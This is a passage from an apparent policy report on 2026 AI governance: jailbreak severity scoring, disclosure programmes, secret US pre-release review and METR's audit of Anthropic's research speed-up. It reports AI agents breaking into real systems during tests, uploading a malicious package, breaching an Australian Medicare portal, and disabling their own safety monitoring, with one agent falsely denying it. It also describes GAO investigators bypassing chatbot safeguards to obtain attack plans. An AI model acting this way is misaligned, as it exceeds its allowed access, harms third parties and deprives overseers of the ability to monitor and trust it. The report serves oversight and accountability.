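Officials complained that Anthropic had known somebody might jailbreak Fable 5 and had released it anyway. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* said this might mean the government was demanding "unhackable" models, which no developer can build. It argued that the important questions were how severe a breach was and how quickly the company could respond.

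It is not clear that officials ever firmly required a guarantee against all jailbreaks, since they ended the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique. They also had some reason to take any bypass seriously, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of "life or death".

Security researchers feared that the order would discourage developers from helping defenders. Stamos told Axios it had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Moussouris argued that no company could release a new frontier model if a request to fix code was enough to trigger controls. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that urgently needed to test their systems (*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

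Moussouris based her warning partly on experience. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, agreed to restrict exports of "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered the information defenders share when they report flaws or respond to attacks. She was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

If other models can do everything that Amazon got from Fable 5, as the researchers argue, then defenders could also use those models for this work and lost little when they lost Fable 5. They lost much more when Mythos 5 went offline, because it was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits and its users did not face the same safeguards as Fable 5's. According to Nextgov, the NSA was using the latest version of Mythos and was among those affected. But Amazon's technique bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, so it was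 not a reason to take Mythos 5 away from approved defenders.

### Scoring the finding on two severity scales

Companies and officials had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. CNAS proposed four measures on 26 June. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

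| What it measures | Anthropic and partners | CNAS | Amazon's finding, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Nothing shown beyond what weaker models can do |
| How many requests it works on | Breadth | Universality | Several flaws, but one kind of request |
| How long a task it can sustain | No separate measure | Depth | Apparently short exchanges joined by manual work |
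| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | No separate measure | Simple wording, then several manual steps |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Very easily, since the wording is public |

Anthropic's scale adds the scores on its four criteria and converts the total into a level from 0 ("Informational") to 4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however widely it has spread. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would be level 0.

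That result depends on scoring the capability gain at zero. If an assessor gave it even the lowest positive score, the other criteria would count too, and "fix this code" would get full marks for discoverability. An assessor might do so if Fable 5 found the flaws much faster or more reliably than other models. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the time or expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic's published comparison covers only whether the other models could do the tasks.

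CNAS has no rule that sets the severity to zero. On its measures, the finding would rate low on unlocks, fairly low on universality and depth, and high on diffusion. These ratings probably justify a repair but not withdrawing the model. However, CNAS does not assign numbers or explain how to combine the measures, so an official who cared most about diffusion could reach a harsher verdict. Its depth measure is an advantage because it distinguishes answering one question from completing a long attack, a difference that explains most of the confusion over UK AISI's results.

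Anthropic's zero rule is useful because it stops officials from treating a widely shared but useless trick as an emergency. But the rating depends on which tasks are tested, so a bypass tried only on easy code would get a zero even if it could do much more. Because the baseline moves, a competitor's stronger model can also lower a jailbreak's rating without anyone having fixed anything.

Assessors can raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but they cannot lower it. A company could still keep the level down by giving low scores on the individual criteria. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the scale but warns that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack.

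### Reporting jailbreaks since June

Anthropic has started to use similar language in its documents. In the system card for a later model, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. It also promised to start countering the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, and to set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the work on the scale and to extend it beyond cyber risks.

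Anthropic's clearest practical change was a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that pressure from the export-control dispute explains why Anthropic is so much more open here than in its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in that programme are paid, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

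OpenAI's bounty program covering such weapons has a similar secrecy rule. These rules keep dangerous instructions away from the public, but they can prevent a researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers inform governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work publicly in general terms once the weakness is repaired or a set waiting period has passed.

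In August, other developers offered less to people reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google argued that jailbreaks need long-term work and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users report a bad answer but not explain how they got it. SpaceXAI gave an email address. Barton-Cooper had used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

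Software companies faced the same problem decades ago. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, contacted all the affected companies and arranged a date for publication. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of flaws in AI models to the same centre. The tool is at an early stage, and developers do not have to respond to the reports.

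## Government review before release, June to December 2026

Officials had acted against Fable 5 three days after its launch, but they acted on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, before it launched, and OpenAI cooperated. Executive Order 14409 had given agencies until the start of August to write a voluntary framework for pre-release reviews, so in June neither side had a finished procedure to follow.

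### How OpenAI came to delay GPT-5.6

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, The Information reported. The request came from the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

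A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who spoke to Altman that Wednesday, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI's own results make the comparison with Mythos plausible. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while producing about a third as many tokens. Sol also found flaws and some building blocks of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "Critical" for cybersecurity, but conceded that benchmarks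 cannot capture every way of combining a model with other tools.

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026), Altman had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". If Altman was right, officials could keep a particular business from using the model during the preview.

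OpenAI complained publicly on the day the preview began, writing in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman called it "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Yet the company described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI said it had accepted the preview as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

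During the preview, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected Axios's description. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, and decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is accurate about the executive order, which creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI cut back its launch at officials' request and expanded it only after more tests and meetings, which makes the official's account of what happened less convincing.

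The public still does not know what CAISI found, or what result would have led officials to ask for a longer delay. UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI said it had countered, while Amazon's apparently much narrower technique led to an export-control order against Fable 5. Officials may have had good reasons for treating the models differently, such as Fable 5's connection to the more capable Mythos 5, but without a published standard, nobody outside the process can check whether they judged the two companies the same way.

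### What has come out about the framework

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The executive order classifies the tests of cyber ability but not the framework, and many people had therefore expected to read it. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

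Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The day after the official's confirmation, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those that would see the details.

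Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios:

| Subject | What has come out | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | The classified threshold; the sources found no clear definition of either term |
| Tests | They measure advanced cyber abilities | The tasks, the scores and the results |
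| Handling of the model | High-security storage, limited access for employees, and detailed logs of who uses it | How long officials can keep a copy |
| Decisions | Several officials take part, not a single office | How they settle disagreements |
| Trusted partners | They get the model before the public does | Their names and how officials choose them |

Axios's report does not make clear whose employees' access the framework limits. If the reported limit applies to the developer's own staff as well as the government's, it could be a burden, because companies increasingly rely on their newest models for their own research. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos internally for six weeks before announcing it.

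Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the public version. That gives testers a realistic picture of the product and its safeguards, but they see the model late in its development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal evaluation, and a review of nearly finished products might not have caught the problem in time.

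### Why open models are exempt

The most surprising detail to emerge is the exemption for open models, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. According to Axios's sources, the framework explicitly states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them. This is backwards in one respect. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so if early review is useful at all, it should be useful for these models.

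There are still reasons for the exemption. The best closed models are ahead of the open ones, so reviewers of closed models will usually find a dangerous new ability before it appears in an open one. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to give the NSA a month to review them. Reviewing only the American open models would delay them but not their Chinese competitors. These arguments become much weaker if an American company decides to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

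### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Until June, CAISI occasionally published its assessments of what models could do. It released a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025 and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026).

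Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to giving it a larger role. But he asked the officials to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because outside researchers and developers build on it. He also pointed out that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Even someone who cares only about competition with China therefore has a reason not to silence the centre.

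Officials could reasonably worry that attackers would learn from a detailed report which model is best at which kind of attack. That would justify removing some results, or delaying them until defenders had fixed the flaws involved. But a complete halt to publication leaves the public dependent on anonymous sources and on companies, which have more reason to repeat the government's praise than its criticism. The public learned from Anthropic that CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, and from an unnamed source that CAISI had tested GPT-5.6.

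The centre has continued some public work, including the DualChem chemistry benchmark. This helps others test models but does not show what the government concluded about a new model before its release.

### Is this licensing without a statute?

The United States does not formally license AI models, because developers can legally release them without going through the review. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review has the same practical effect as licensing. The administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access, and influences when the public can use a model.

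Conner concedes that no single step created this system. But OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch two weeks after Anthropic lost its newest products to the export-control order. Every other developer could see what might happen to a company that refused. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department came close to confirming this at the July hearing, when he talked about his bureau's tools for restricting models.

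The timing does not fit perfectly, because OpenAI had begun working with officials before the action against Fable 5. It may have cooperated partly out of habit, because it had given government testers early access since 2024. In late June, officials made a new request, asking it to keep a finished product from most of its customers. This is a much greater burden on a developer than giving testers a copy.

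Conner is more worried about abuse. Since the rules and the partners are secret, he writes, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family had invested release its own. He presents these as possibilities and offers no evidence that either has happened, but the secrecy would make such favouritism hard for outsiders to detect.

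A developer might in some ways be better off with a real licensing law. Such a law would normally set out criteria, a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. If officials had asked OpenAI in July to keep GPT-5.6 in preview for another two months, OpenAI would have had no official decision to challenge in court.

### The case for the informal review

The danger was developing faster than Congress could plausibly have acted. Eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI previewed a model that rivalled it at writing exploits. California's legislature took nearly seven months to pass SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. An informal request took effect within days and ended within two weeks. It also gave officials a far less disruptive alternative to another export-control order.

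Some secrecy is also necessary, for the list of partners as well as the tests. A criminal group that knew which 20 companies had GPT-5.6 would know whose passwords to steal, and a small group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April.

The companies that attended the August meeting accepted the proposed arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Many of them had wanted predictable rules, and OpenAI had called for a "repeatable process" when it announced the preview. Conner himself accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

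This is a good defence of having a review, but not of keeping the whole procedure secret. Officials can hide the test questions and still publish who decides, how long the review may take and how a company can object. The argument from consent is also hard to assess while companies have reason to fear refusing. It would be much stronger if a developer declined the review, released its model and suffered no retaliation.

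### Who loses from the secrecy

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the arrangement favours the large companies that have read the rules. A start-up training its first powerful closed model cannot easily find out whether it will qualify for review, so it cannot plan its launch around a possible delay. If it qualifies, it must negotiate with officials who have been dealing with its larger competitors for months. Those competitors also had a chance to comment on the draft.

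Developers of open models have a somewhat different complaint. The framework apparently exempts their releases, so they avoid a delay that OpenAI and Anthropic may face. But officials largely left them out of the discussions, so they can't tell how secure the exemption is or what might end it.

People who maintain open-source software may lose more. Models like Mythos are good at finding flaws in their programs, so maintainers would benefit from seeing those flaws before attackers do. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that independent developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. The secrecy also affects the chosen companies' competitors, which may not know that a rival has had a better model for weeks.

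### The senators' letter and the coalition

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration on the day officials confirmed that the framework was final. They requested answers to nine questions within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what legal powers officials would use, whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and how a company could contest a decision. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable flaw and from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, a question directly relevant to the Fable 5 dispute.

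The senators feared that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, which the US government cannot switch off, though they did not oppose restrictions as such. As an example, they cited the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. They wrote that it had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked too much of the work. That example concerns refusals more than government review, but the senators argued that secret rules could make American developers even more cautious. They asked the administration to work with Congress on a law.

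Many of these questions still had no public answer more than two months later. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question has a partial answer, since the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September, but it is not known whether the companies needed American approval for this.

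On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). The signatories disagree about how much government should regulate, and include Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies shape regulation in their own favour.

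### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed requests for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued four agencies, asking the court to speed up the documents' release. The group says in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it supports testing frontier models. It requested the framework's text, the legal basis, the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, but not the classified tests or thresholds.

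It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July. The government had announced the programme in a short press release without naming the companies involved or giving their terms. Protect Democracy argued that Congress needed this information soon, because the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to expire.

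In September Protect Democracy and the administration agreed to narrow the request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did have to give Protect Democracy an index describing each record.

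The framework is seven pages long. The government withheld it partly under a national security exemption that covers only properly classified information, but an official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain both classified and unclassified material. If it contains both, the law would normally require officials to release any parts they could reasonably separate, but they said there were none.

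The only record the government identified on the legal basis for the framework and the clearinghouse was a draft executive order from 24 May that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. The draft may contain a sound legal argument, but it predates both programmes, which gives critics more reason to ask which law supports what the agencies have done since.

The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government argued that the names came from confidential customer lists the companies had submitted. Together, the messages and this argument are the best available evidence for Altman's account of the GPT-5.6 preview. Officials evidently approved which of the listed customers could have early access, although the White House can still maintain that it never approved a release.

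By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records. The case for protecting customers' names looks fairly strong, since the names could reveal business relationships and help attackers choose targets. The government would have a harder time persuading a judge that every sentence of the framework is equally sensitive, especially after officials had explained the framework to several competing companies.

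### What review later models had

The messages about trusted partners run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, so officials were still clearing customers ten weeks after that model's general release. Some of the later messages may concern Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not yet opened to the public, and others may concern GPT-6 Astra. The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not identify the models or the companies.

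Google's Gemini 4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all seem to meet the framework's reported definition, because they are closed models and among the most capable available. Their developers also had reasons to take part, since Anthropic had promised in June to give officials earlier access to significant new models, and OpenAI and Google had helped review the draft. The government therefore probably saw these models before the public did.

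The released index cannot confirm this because the government compiled it before GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out in November. More importantly, a similar index for the autumn would not show whether a review changed anything. A list of approved partners shows who could use a model early, but not whether officials asked the developer to strengthen a safeguard or postpone a launch. The public learned about GPT-5.6's delay mainly because OpenAI's chief executive complained about it.

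## Outside checks on the companies' own assessments, July to December 2026

The export-control order and the government's review of new models were meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. But no malicious user was involved when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models. Classifiers that detect harmful requests do little to prevent such break-ins, so a company has to isolate its tests, limit what its agents may do, and monitor them. The company is usually the first to know when those measures fail, and sometimes the only one to know.

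### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that Claude models taking cybersecurity tests had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems outside the company. Claude Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

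Anthropic judged the models' attacks misaligned, meaning that they departed from what the developers intended, although the models had some excuse because testers had told them the targets were imaginary. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The finding of misalignment is believable because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders would need Anthropic's records to check the more favourable finding about concealment. Neither finding covers a separate incident that British government testers reported.

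In the spring, outside testers had found that Mythos Preview could not discover a new way out of a properly configured sandbox. The four incidents don't contradict that result, because the models already had a connection they should not have had. But they weaken any safety argument that relies on containment, since containment requires someone to configure every test correctly.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Carelessness at one company is a weak explanation, since four leading developers were affected.

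OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). METR did its own brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack, looking at how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task and treats the monitoring as an obstacle. The company conceded that it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the behavior was benign, it weakened the monitoring,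 which is a problem for a developer that relies on monitoring to catch mistakes.

### Australia's complaint about the Medicare breach

In one of OpenAI's incidents, in June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

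The delay is harder to excuse than the breach. A company may need weeks to work out what its agents did and why, but it can tell the owner of a system about the breach long before then. Until the owner knows, it can't check what the intruder saw or close the gap. The damage turned out to be small, but that does little to excuse the delay, since the Australians couldn't establish this while they knew nothing about the breach.

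The new reporting laws might not have solved this. They require developers to report to the AI Office in Brussels or to a state agency in California, but give a foreign government whose computers were attacked no right to be told about the attack.

### The auditors' covert tests

On 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, released the results of covert tests from the spring. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reported that investigators had obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

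Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO tested the four most used chatbots as of April. GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario and labelled the results A to D. Its published summary does not show which company's product gave which answer.

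All four chatbots' safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed them with common techniques. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan with specific targets, timing and methods. GAO then used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to judge whether the plans were viable.

The secrecy is the best feature of the design, because in a bounty programme or a pre-release test the developer knows who the attackers are and usually sets the rules. GAO tested the products as the public gets them, including the account monitoring that companies often cite as their last layer of defence. Its success also fits the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 finding that safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology.

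The tests are weaker as a measure of uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and says the added danger comes from speed, because the chatbots combined it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". The summary describes no second team attempting the same plans with only a search engine, so the comparison looks more like an informed judgement than a measurement, though it may well be right. GAO also warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The results can't be used to rank the four companies, because two chatbots were tested on one scenario and two on the other.

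GAO obviously could not carry out any of the plans either, so the experts' opinion is the only evidence that they would have worked.

A conventional bomb or a physical attack on the grid mostly falls outside the companies' own frameworks, and SB 53 does not count harm from information that was already public, so the companies had not necessarily misjudged their models under those frameworks. The chatbots' first reactions show that the companies intended to block such requests but had spent less effort on them than on biology. According to Bot Mutiny, company officials generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety.

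### METR and Anthropic on the speed of AI research

METR and Anthropic disagreed about a different kind of danger. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, models could improve faster than developers can test them or governments can react. Anthropic's safety framework therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

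In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but that other evidence published since the model's release had persuaded it.

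The August risk report caused a sharper dispute because METR could compare its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

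Both versions gave an estimate below two, so the public one was not false, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it might be to its own threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

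#### What METR saw and what it estimated

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis.

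The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the scores' rate of increase since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
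| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using the redacted evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The range is wide, and the confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The METR team was not unanimous about the overall judgement. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that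 it is therefore unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

The unreleased models did strengthen the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that reading difficult. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't looking for one.

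The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The two figures are less contradictory than they look. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

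rate of progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Better models come from both algorithms and training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which implies four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because later discoveries are harder to make.

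The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, doubling the rate would take only about 2.8 times the labour. The poll is also poor evidence, because people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose. But the calculation shows how researchers could feel ten times as productive while their company's models improved only twice as fast.

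#### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list important evidence it could not discuss.

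Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, replied in a post on X that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information that could show other laboratories how to speed up.

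That defence is stronger than most appeals to commercial secrecy, because publishing a guide to faster AI development would be counterproductive if the worry is that development is moving too fast. But the same argument lets Anthropic withhold the evidence on the very point where its assessment is disputed. METR acknowledged that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Having a body with legal powers read the evidence in confidence would ease the problem, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

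Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up in August was just under two, and METR's in October was about two. The uncertainty around either estimate is much larger than the gap between them. The two sides disagreed about how a company should describe an estimate whose range of uncertainty includes the company's own threshold. In 2025 Anthropic had applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By that standard, the August result would have counted as reaching the threshold, because the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two.

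Anthropic then changed its position within about a week. In early November, according to Cotra, it told prospective investors in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's 6 November report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis. This let Anthropic accept METR's practical conclusion without conceding that its own August report had been wrong.

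### Evaluators inside the companies

METR could challenge the August report only because it had seen the private version. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies, though on rather different terms.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it could not publish all safety-relevant material, because some would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators should see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the six have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal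 authority of bank examiners.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to match this kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead describes pilots with four groups, each working within an agreed scope.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
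| Access | Similar to an employee's | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The groups publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
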